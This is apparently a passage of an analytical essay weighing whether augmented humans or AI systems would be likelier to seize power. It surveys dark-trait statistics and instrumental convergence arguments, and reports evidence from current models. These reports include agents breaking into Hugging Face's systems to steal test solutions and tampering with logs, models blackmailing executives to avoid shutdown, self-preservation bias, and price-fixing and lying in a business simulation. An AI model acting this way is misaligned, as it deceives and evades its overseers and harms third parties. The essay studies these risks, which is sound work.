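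Bendahan and colleagues also gave their participants an intelligence test, partly because countries with higher average scores tend to have less corruption. That pattern may have little to do with intelligence, since richer countries also have better schools and courts. The researchers did not single out intelligence among the traits that predicted how quickly leaders became more selfish.

### Who seeks power, and who would seek augmentation

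The psychologist Dacher Keltner disagrees with Cotra about who gets power. According to *Avoiding the Perils of Power* (2016), his research suggests that considerate people are more likely than bullies to gain it in many settings, because groups prefer leaders who will serve the common good. Keltner also believes that power changes people, and that these leaders tend to become more selfish once they have it.

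Both could be right about different ways of gaining power. Colleagues choose a team leader partly for her manners, but people can buy an implant without being popular. Augmentation sold on the open market would favour people who wanted it badly and could pay. If an institution chose the candidates, Keltner's pattern might apply, along with his warning about what would happen to them afterwards.

The people most worth keeping out have strong dark traits, which are personality traits that predict harm to others. The main ones are psychopathy (callousness combined with reckless or antisocial behaviour), narcissism (self-importance and entitlement), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and sadism (enjoyment of others' suffering). *The Dark Path to Eternal Life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) found that people who score higher on Machiavellianism are more likely to approve of mind uploading.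 Manipulative people have some reason to like the idea, since a mind that lives indefinitely can wait a long time for a plan to work. But approving of uploading in a survey is much easier than agreeing to have your brain sliced up, so the finding is only weak evidence about who would volunteer.

Benson-Tilsen worried that reckless people might be the first to choose augmentation, and applies the same argument to governments in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. If most countries disapproved of the technology, those that allowed it might also be the ones that ignored agreements on AI. A regime that forced its citizens to accept augmentation could also force them to do dangerous research.

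Benson-Tilsen also describes how augmented people might later become more willing to break norms. Persecution might make them antisocial. If they were the most intelligent people alive, they might be too confident in judging when a rule no longer applied. They might form a close community whose members made the same mistakes and failed to correct one another. Ordinary people, having little experience of such minds, might find it harder to tell when augmented people were lying.

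How strongly augmentation selects for bad character would depend on the method. People who get implants today are mostly paralysed and don't want them out of ambition. That could change if healthy people could buy a useful implant. A child whose parents choose genetic enhancement has not volunteered, though she may inherit some of her parents' recklessness and will probably be influenced by it as she grows up. The selection could be strongest for an early brain emulation that destroyed the original brain, since few contented people would agree to it, although some volunteers would be dying people who wanted to live.

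### How common dark traits are

Dark traits vary by degree, so any figure for how many people have one depends on where researchers draw the line. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% of the general population are psychopaths. The estimate was 1.2% with the strictest common test, which weighs criminal behaviour heavily. For samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives, the estimate was 12.9%.

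Estimates for narcissistic personality disorder vary just as much. Trull and colleagues (2010) found it in 6.2% of 43,093 American adults, using a definition that required at least one symptom to cause problems at work or in relationships. Winsper and colleagues (2020) estimated 1.9% in a meta-analysis.

Milder signs are more common. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries have answered a short questionnaire by Moshagen and colleagues on the "dark factor", a general tendency behind the separate traits. About one in six agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About one in eight disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Some of the people who gave these answers may have been joking, but other respondents probably made themselves sound nicer than they are.

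These figures do not measure how many people would try to seize power. Many psychopaths are too impulsive to carry out a long plan, which presumably limits the harm they do. An augmentation that improved patience and concentration without affecting callousness would remove that limit. Millidge worries about highly intelligent sociopaths who can plan for years. Such people are rare partly because these qualities do not often occur together.

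### One dangerous person in a hundred

If dangerous people are even modestly more likely than others to seek augmentation, a small group of augmented people could be much more likely to include one. Suppose that 1% of people have a dangerous trait and that they are three times as likely as others to volunteer for augmentation. Their share of the volunteers is then 3 ÷ (3 + 99), or about 2.9%. If 100 people are augmented, the chance that at least one has the trait is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, when they are a random sample of the population, and about 95% when they are volunteers.

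The factor of three is invented, but it looks reasonable given the figures for psychopathy. The rate is 4.5% in the general population and 12.9% in the occupational samples, so people with the trait would have to be about three times as likely as others to end up in those jobs. The table applies the same factor to two different starting rates.

| Share of people with the trait | Share among volunteers | At least one in 10 volunteers | At least one in 100 volunteers |
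|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2.9% | 26% | 95% |
| 4.5% | 12.4% | 73% | almost 100% |

Selection most affects the chance of including anyone dangerous when the group is small. If 1% of people have a dangerous trait, selection raises the chance that a group of 10 includes at least one of them from about 10% to 26%. A million augmented people would include thousands with the trait however they were chosen, so the share who had it would matter more than whether anyone did.

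Choosing people by lottery would bring the chance that at least one of 100 has the trait back down from 95% to 63%, if no winner refused. Testing could reduce it further. Suppose a test rejects 80% of people with the trait and mistakenly rejects 10% of the rest. It would lower the chance to about 49% among volunteers and about 20% among lottery winners. But all existing tests of dark traits can be deliberately faked, and intelligent, patient people would be best at faking them. Neither a lottery nor a test would prevent power from affecting the people selected. Bendahan and colleagues chose their leaders at random, and most of those who gained power still broke the rule they had endorsed.

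If the first brain emulations all came from three volunteers, the chance that at least one had the trait would be about 9%, compared with 3% for three people chosen at random. This is much lower than 95%, but if one did have it, that dangerous person could have as many copies as there were computers to run them.

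## Whether a machine without evolved drives would seek power

A machine built from scratch would have no ancestors who fought over food or status. If power is dangerous because of inherited motives, nobody would need to test such a machine for dark traits, and Vinge was right to think it might be more benign than an augmented human. Some well-known scientists go further and argue that people who fear a machine takeover have misunderstood what intelligence is.

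### Clever without being ambitious

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, Steven Pinker doubts that AI will subjugate us. He argues that intelligence is skill at reaching goals, which is different from having any particular goal. Natural selection, a competitive process, gave humans both this skill and a taste for power, so he thinks people who expect a clever machine to want power are projecting their own psychology onto it.

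Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that because machines never had to evolve, they lack the survival instinct that leads people to dominate others. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* quotes their view that intelligence supplies "merely the means" to a goal, and reports that they link the urge to dominate more with testosterone than with intelligence. Bendahan and colleagues' results on testosterone fit this view but don't prove it.

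If they are right, a machine would not enjoy ruling people or resent a rival. The tax lawyer wants to run the firm partly because she is vain, and a program that did her job would have no vanity. But people often seek power without enjoying it. A doctor who wants to reform a hospital may reluctantly apply to run it because its director controls the budget.

### Any goal can go with any intelligence

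Many people who fear machines agree with Pinker, LeCun and Zador that intelligence does not supply goals. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives examples of a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron.

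The orthogonality thesis undermines both the assumption that a clever machine would be cruel and the hope that it would be kind. Harris thought that better reasoning improves people's behaviour. If the thesis is true, any such improvement depends on something people already care about, and a machine might not care about it.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. Gallow notes that engineers who train a machine for a task may be more likely to produce one that wants to do that task than one with some arbitrary desire. He sets this doubt aside for the sake of argument, but it matters a great deal in practice because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random.

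### The robot that fetches coffee

Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue many of the same instrumental goals, which are goals that serve as means to something else. This claim is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's list of these goals consists of survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later writers added power, which covers most of the list.

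The computer scientist Stuart Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. As Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, recounts it, the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The argument runs as follows:

1. The robot's only goal is to bring someone a cup of coffee.
2. It picks whichever plan makes the coffee most likely to arrive.
3. If anyone switches it off on the way, the coffee won't arrive.
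4. A plan that stops people from switching it off is therefore better, other things being equal.
5. The same is true of a plan that stops people from changing its goal to fetching tea, or that secures the money and electricity it needs.
6. People control the switch, the money and the electricity, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to take control of them.

Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee. It has a 98% chance of succeeding if nobody interferes, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will switch it off first. Its chance of success is therefore about 88% (0.9 × 0.98). If it can disable the switch with no downside, its chance goes back up to 98%. The robot will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no fear of death.

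*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a machine would not need anger or ambition to seek power. It compares a human who gets in a machine's way to a wall, since both are obstacles to the machine's goal. It uses the chess program Stockfish as an example of a machine that pursues a goal without human desires or emotions. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy, and it finds another plan when one is blocked. LeCun and Zador's point that machines lack a survival instinct does not answer this argument, because MIRI thinks a capable machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off even without that instinct.

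Stockfish also supports the other side of the argument. It plays far better than any human but has never tried to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it chooses only among chess moves. Steps 4 to 6 apply to a machine only if its plans account for its off switch and the people near it. Companies are now building such machines, because an assistant that can't plan around real-world obstacles is of little use.

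The example also depends heavily on the word "only" in the first step. Disabling the switch gains the robot about a tenth of a cup of coffee on average. If the robot also valued leaving the switch alone even slightly more than that, it would not disable it. This second value would make the robot safe, though it would have to be stronger if the robot had more to gain.

### Useful things that nobody steals

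Critics of instrumental convergence start from this second value. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He separates three claims that writers often treat as one: that power would be useful for most goals, that most intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Fears of a takeover depend on the third claim, but the coffee example mostly supports the first.

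Gallow makes a similar point about the drawbacks of seeking power. Being a billionaire would help him, but he is not trying to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. If a machine wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to accumulate resources would make you wait longer. People sometimes reply that gaining power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about what the machine wants. This is correct, but some drawbacks, such as the time required and the risk of failure, would presumably be smaller for a more capable machine with almost any goal.

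Even an agent that seeks power may stop well before it causes a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere. States also hold back because their competitors can retaliate, so the comparison is less reassuring if one side becomes much stronger than all the others.

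Thorstad doubts that a very intelligent machine would have a goal as crude as the coffee robot's. Russell imagined a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test treatments. Thorstad described this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already far from the best available. GPT-4o refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. Thorstad accepts that training can go wrong. Researchers rewarded one simple program for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such errors become rarer and smaller in systems that have learned from a wide range of situations.

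MIRI replies that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. A conversation with GPT-4o shows that the model can explain why people object to giving everyone cancer, but it is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do if it could act. The tax lawyer's imitator could likewise give all her answers without having her scruples.

### Shuffling a machine's goals

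Some researchers have tried to replace these examples with proofs. Thorstad examines the best-known theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, each state gives the agent some reward. They take any assignment of rewards, shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice. Choices that keep more states within reach are favoured at least as often as choices that keep fewer.

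Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and settle permanently in any of three other states. If four different rewards are assigned to these four states in every possible order, the off state has the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments. A patient agent would therefore avoid being switched off in the other three quarters, even without a survival instinct.

In one of his objections, Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a set of 97 linked states in which the machine does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. The best of the 100 states is then in Dreamland in 97% of the shuffles, so by the same reasoning most machines would choose to go there. If they would, the danger is easy to remove. If they would not, presumably because a sophisticated machine would treat one kind of sheep-counting as much like another, then counting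 states is a poor way to predict what machines will do.

He also denies that the machine could easily have had a shuffled version of its values. If he met an old lady who needed help crossing the street, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his preferences among these options would make him a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of shuffles that make him a criminal, but it would not make him any more likely to commit a crime, because the values he got from his upbringing were not random.

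Training does not choose a machine's values at random either. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone can't predict how any actual machine will behave. But his own case rests on the effect of his upbringing, and people know much more about how upbringing shapes children than about how training shapes machines. Shuffling goals is a way to represent not knowing what they are, so it becomes less useful as people learn more about them.

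### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also treats goals as random, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each possible outcome a random score for how well it would satisfy her. Before the scores are drawn, no outcome is expected to score higher than any other, high scores are as likely as equally low ones, and learning one score reveals nothing about the rest. Once they are set, Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected score.

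Gallow proves that when Sia faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would make her rich and the other would destroy her. But he finds three biases when she has more options or later choices to make.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result may satisfy her desires very well or very badly, while a gamble over many results averages the good with the bad and so is less often her best option. The effect can be modest. In one of Gallow's examples, she has about a 38%, 33% and 29% chance of choosing each of three acts.

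She also tends to choose acts that leave her more choices later. Suppose someone offers her five prizes, one a day, and she can accept only one. The first will be her favourite only 20% of the time, so she will wait on the first day the other 80% of the time.

Finally, she tends to keep her present desires. Suppose that if she keeps them she can choose either *a* or *b*, and if she changes them she will certainly choose *a*. There are three possible results: *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If each is equally likely to be her favourite, the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three, because two of the three results require it.

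Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or power. He uses Russian roulette to show that wanting more choices is not the same as wanting to live. Sia, his hypothetical AI, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, which kills her one time in six but otherwise gives her the same choice again. Most of her possible plans start with pulling the trigger, so she will probably pull it. The example is rather contrived, since in ordinary life an agent usually has to stay alive to keep its choices open.

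The result about pairs of acts doesn't show that Sia is unlikely to gather resources. Suppose she has ten possible plans, nine of which begin with earning money. In any pair, each plan is equally likely to be the better one, but if all ten are equally likely to be the best, she will start by earning money 90% of the time. How likely she is to gather resources depends on how many of the good plans require them, which Gallow's model leaves open.

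Gallow's assumption that each score is independent of the others is also unrealistic. An agent that gives a high score to a world with a million paperclips will probably give a high score to one with a million and one. In a reply to critics, Gallow said he had used the most natural distribution he could think of, and asked them which one they would use instead. That's a fair challenge to anyone who claims that most goals lead to power-seeking, because the claim has no meaning without a way to count goals.

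Other philosophers dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational. Someone who gives up the goal of playing the piano does not fail to do what that goal requires, because she no longer has it. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

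### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney partly vindicates instrumental convergence. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. The agent cares only about these outcomes, and the value it places on each is random. Tarsney assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable, that any set of values is possible, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

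Tarsney defines having more power as being able to bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. A person who can only flip a coin between tea and coffee has less power than one who can also choose coffee outright. He proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely to choose it than the other. If the position extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and would accept at least a small risk to reach it.

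Survival usually fits the weaker of these descriptions. A machine that survives could choose to do nothing, which would lead to much the same future as its destruction, or it could do many other things. Free information also fits the weaker description, because the machine can always ignore it. Money and computing power may come close to the stronger one, though Tarsney admits this involves a good deal of idealisation.

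Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival partly because Gallow allows Sia to care about how she reaches an outcome, while Tarsney's agent does not. Sia might want to calculate the digits of π and resent any interruption, even one that would help her calculate more digits later. Tarsney accepts that a machine could be averse to seeking power, but thinks that someone who knew nothing about its values should consider an attraction to power just as likely.

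Tarsney also proves that his result has a limit. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and no definition of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what a random agent will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent can have either the power to veto one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or the power to make one three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows its chance of getting an outcome it likes.

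| | Veto one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---:|---:|
| Likes every outcome but one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please would choose the veto, while one that is hard to please would choose the other power. Which of the two is "more power" therefore depends on the agent's goals.

The limit matters much less if a machine could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for any goal his agent might have, and almost absolute power would be almost as attractive. A machine with a good chance of getting either would therefore have good reason to try, unless its prospects were already excellent or the attempt would require a large sacrifice. In a world where many agents hold one another in check, as people mostly do now, instrumental convergence predicts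 much less.

On Tarsney's account, a machine could seek great power if it consistently pursued its goals, cared more about outcomes than about how it reached them, and had a realistic chance of success without unacceptable losses. Human control would also have to get in the way of its goals. He notes that one agent's power does not always reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict begins when they want different toppings and won't give way.

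He does not claim that real machines will have random goals, and he leaves open whether it will be hard to give them good ones. His result still casts doubt on the idea that a machine's motives can be judged separately from its abilities. Greater ability raises *H* in the calculation *p* × *H*. It also raises *p* if it brings absolute power within reach, because a machine that had no reason to seize control when it was weak may have one when it is strong. Power may raise *p* in humans by bringing out inherited motives, but the rise in a machine would not depend on such motives.

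### What present systems do

Language models can show whether an AI system behaves as instrumental convergence predicts, although they are an imperfect test of a machine without human motives because they learn from human writing. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models choose between a system already in use and a candidate to replace it. As the existing system, a model tended to favor itself when the candidate was only slightly better. As the candidate, most models favored themselves as soon as there was any difference. The bias shrank as the candidate's advantage grew, and some models then accepted replacement. A preference that yields to clear evidence is much weaker than a drive to survive in all circumstances, although these models were also giving up very little.

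A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reached a somewhat different conclusion about the motive.

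*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to learn how the scoring program worked.

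If METR is right, the agents harmed another company without any apparent wish to dominate it. They broke into someone else's computers to get information about the scoring because it was useful to them. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this pattern, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines without a drive for power will be harmless. The agents also cooperated on a large scale, though nothing suggests that they felt loyalty to one another.

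The incident is much weaker evidence that machines would attempt a takeover. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and METR did not conclude that they were seeking lasting control over anyone. The test was also meant to measure skill at breaking into computers, so they may have been more inclined to do it than an agent doing ordinary office work. About 500 agents did not join the attack. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, but some of the others may never have had the opportunity.

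The agents' motive is also uncertain. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to infer it largely from records of what the agents wrote. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An agent's written reasoning may also omit some causes of its behaviour, as people's explanations of their own conduct often do.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents involving all the major AI companies, and that METR wants independent researchers to find out what "motives" drove the worst ones and how training produced them. Their findings would help settle the disagreement between Thorstad and MIRI. If the agents cheated because their training had rewarded high scores however they got them, better training might make the next agents behave. If agents trained in many different ways and for different goals kept breaking into places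 they had no permission to enter, it would be much harder to blame a mistake in any one company's training.

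## What AI systems take from human text, and whether a human takeover would be worse

Agents like those that broke into Hugging Face's systems run on large language models. These models learn how people think and act from an enormous amount of human writing, not from a copied brain, and their developers then train them to behave like a particular kind of assistant. So neither Vinge's hope that a machine might be free of humans' evolved aggression nor Salamon's fear that a machine's values could be almost anything quite applies to them.

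### From many characters to one

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict how a piece of text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, describe an example from the company's Claude models in *The Persona Selection Model*. They gave a pretrained model the start of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. In the model's continuation, David wrote her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the model needs some grasp of ambition and of how ambitious people treat their rivals. Human motives enter at this stage only as things the model can portray. It can also portray a saint, and it has no settled character of its own.

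In the second stage, post-training, developers show the model conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust it until the assistant's replies are helpful and harmless. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one character from the many that the model can already portray. If so, developers can choose a character who doesn't act on a particular motive, but the model will still be able to portray characters who do. Developers also increasingly reward the model for results, such as working software, which could give it goals that come from neither human nature nor the developers' intentions.

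The best evidence for their account comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model to put security flaws in its code. The model's answers also began to express a wish to harm humans, though nothing in the training examples did. Marks and colleagues explain that a person who secretly plants flaws is probably malicious, so the training made the assistant more like a malicious person. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples openly asked for flawed code. In one of OpenAI's models, researchers traced the change to a pattern of internal activity that also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters.

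Human traits also appear in AI systems when no developer wanted them. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

It is less clear whether the assistant's character explains everything the system does. Marks and colleagues discuss two opposite views. In one, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the assistant as a mask. In the other, the model is like a computer's operating system, which has no goals, and only the character it runs has any. In their experiment, a coin flip would decide whether Claude got an easy probability question or a request to help poison a city's water, and the model had to complete the *user's* sentence announcing the result. It chose the side that led to the probability question 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Before post-training,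 the model had typically given the two sides about equal chances in such tests. The assistant's preferences had apparently affected the user's words, which is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the operating system view.

Marks and colleagues leave the question open. They point out that programs have learned to play superhuman chess without any human examples, so purposeful behaviour can arise without a human character behind it. They expect that much more post-training might produce more behaviour of this kind, though they saw no clear sign of this in 2025.

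### Blackmail in an invented company

In 2025 Anthropic published tests that put its own and other companies' models in fictional dilemmas. Some of the models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one scenario in which the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair.

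An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. For each of 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write 1,200 stories about characters who felt it, and recorded the model's internal activity as it processed them. They compared the average activity across emotions and found a distinctive pattern for each one. The patterns seem to respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, when a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became more dangerous.

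The researchers also strengthened or weakened patterns while the model worked. Strengthening "desperate" made blackmail more common, and strengthening "calm" made it less common. A moderate increase in "angry" also made blackmail more common, but after a large increase the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage, as a person in a rage might.

Anthropic reports that the model acquired these patterns in pretraining and that post-training changed how strongly they respond. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that the patterns do not show that the model feels anything. The model could be dangerous even without feelings, because what it learned from descriptions of desperate people can make it act like a desperate person.

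### Where the behaviour came from

The emotion experiments fit the idea that language models inherit a kind of self-preservation from human writing, which is full of people who fight to keep their jobs and their lives. But the models may have been imitating the AIs of science fiction, which often turn on their makers, or training that rewarded results may have taught them to remove obstacles.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated the causes of such behaviour. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded it, either in the part meant to make Claude harmless or in the part meant to make it capable. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Almost all of that training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary chat, so when a model acted alone with access to email, it fell back on what it had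 learned in pretraining. In their view, it treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would.

Two of their results support this. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had stopped playing the character its developers had trained. Models also misbehaved less after training on invented stories about admirable AIs, none written specifically about blackmail. In one experiment, training on a large collection of such stories, along with documents about Claude's principles, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

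These results are good evidence that the behaviour depends on text, but they don't show which text. Many of the stories had characters who stayed calm under pressure and handled self-criticism well. The stories might have worked by replacing what the model had learned about fictional robots, or what it had learned about how frightened people behave.

The case against the third explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues rejected it partly because their models kept improving during further training by reward. But that training used tasks chosen to make models harmless, so it is weak evidence of what happens when developers reward a model for finishing software or winning a contest. The Hugging Face agents, which tried hard to learn how a program would score them, look more like a product of training for results than like characters from a film.

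The models' written reasoning can also leave the source of their behavior unclear. In an example from Kutasov and colleagues, a model reasons that its goal is to serve American interests, that being shut down would prevent this, and that it must therefore stop the shutdown. This is the same argument as in Russell's coffee robot example, with a goal supplied by the scenario. The model might have worked out the argument from that goal, or it might have learned it from human writing on the subject.

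### How much training has removed

Kutasov and colleagues also tested ways to remove the behaviour. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a similar temptation. Across three tests, on blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, its average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

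A very large set of these examples worked only as well as a much smaller set in which a *user* faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This is encouraging because it suggests that the model learned something more general than how to pass the test.

The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail evaluation. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence of good behavior than the later models' scores, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

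A model that stops blackmailing can also still behave badly in other ways. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, had to run a business for maximum profit. It fixed prices with its competitors and lied to suppliers. Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't think of, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science". Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, which other companies' models may not resemble.

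### Davidson's comparison

If developers can choose which human traits an AI acts on, they might produce something better than a human. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that to some extent they already have. Davidson studies how a few people might use AI to seize power, and works at Forethought, a research group in Oxford.

Dictators have always needed other people to collect taxes and carry guns. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Davidson says that if AI systems did most of the useful work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation. The head of a leading AI company might divert 1% of its computing power to planning a coup, which Davidson thinks could be like having a million very clever people work on nothing else. The head of the company might also train AI systems to be secretly loyal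 to him, and those systems could build the same loyalty into their successors.

Davidson asks whether such a person would rule worse than an AI that had seized power. He first compares the average human with the average AI, and thinks the comparison favours the AI. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and ordinary life often still does. Developers can choose what to reward in an AI, and Davidson, like Millidge, thinks they can monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person.

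A commenter on the original version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, collected some relevant experiments. In one, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for humans. In another, agents could give to one another over many generations. Groups based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to cooperate, while groups based on GPT-4o stopped giving. The commenter pointed out that the models had nothing real to gain or lose, which makes generosity easy.

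### Only those who would seize power

Davidson compares the kind of human who would seize power with the kind of AI that would. Comparing the average human with the average AI would be misleading, because most humans will never try to take over the world and perhaps most AIs won't either.

The AI looks worse in this comparison. We know roughly how much human values vary, and most people like friendship, games and love, but we know much less about the values of future AIs. Even if we expect AI values to be better on average, the worst possible AI values are much worse than the worst human ones, and a takeover would be a sign that the AI had such values.

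As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose we could score how good a being's values are, and that human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Our estimate for an AI is a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, because we are much less sure what its values would be. If only beings that score below −2 seize power, 2.3% of humans and 15.9% of possible AIs would do so. Those humans would score −2.4 on average and those AIs −3.6, so we would expect an AI that seized power to be a worse ruler than a human who did, even though we expect AIs in general to have better values.

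But Davidson then argues that whether someone seizes power depends less on how good their aims are than on whether they respect the law and other people's property and freedom. An AI might lack this restraint and still want people to be happy. An AI takeover would show that the developers had failed to teach the AI restraint, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good aims.

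In the next table, the same proportions of humans and AIs seize power, but now the ones who do so are those with the least restraint, because they lack it. The correlation measures how closely restraint goes with good values. At 1 the two go together perfectly, which gives the same result as before, and at 0 they are unrelated.

| Correlation between restraint and good values | Average human who seizes power | Average AI that seizes power |
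|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

With these numbers, the AI is the better ruler if the correlation is below about 0.45. But the correlation may differ between humans and AIs, and Davidson gives reasons to think it is high for humans. People who would seize the world for themselves probably have strong dark traits, so their lack of restraint is strong evidence about their values. If the correlation were 0.5 for humans and 0.2 for AIs, the human would score −1.2 and the AI 0.1.

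The worst humans may also have worse motives than an AI would. Some humans want their enemies to suffer, while an AI with strange goals might destroy people only because they were in its way. Davidson thinks revenge and sadism are less likely in an AI, partly because developers will try not to reward them. Marks and colleagues give a reason to be less sure of this. If a model portrays its assistant as a human-like character whom people have mistreated, it might also portray the character as resentful, and the assistant might sabotage its developer in revenge. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger for a machine that learned nothing from people than for the language models he mostly has in mind.

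He adds that a human ruler might make a catastrophic mistake that a highly intelligent AI would avoid, though a human who took an AI's advice could avoid it too. But he also argues that future AIs will probably spend much more of their training on automated tasks that reward efficiency rather than kindness. An AI that mainly cared about using resources well and finishing on time might fill the future with something that had hardly any value for humans.

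In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson tentatively concludes that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. One reader concluded from the same arguments that a human takeover would probably be better.

### Replies about the AI

The most important reply to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* came from evhub, a commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He thought Davidson was right only if it is easy to give AIs good values. Davidson answered that this affects how likely a takeover is, but he was asking how bad one would be. evhub thought it affects both, because if alignment is hard, an AI that takes over probably has terrible values. He also expected alignment to get harder as companies trained their models more for results.

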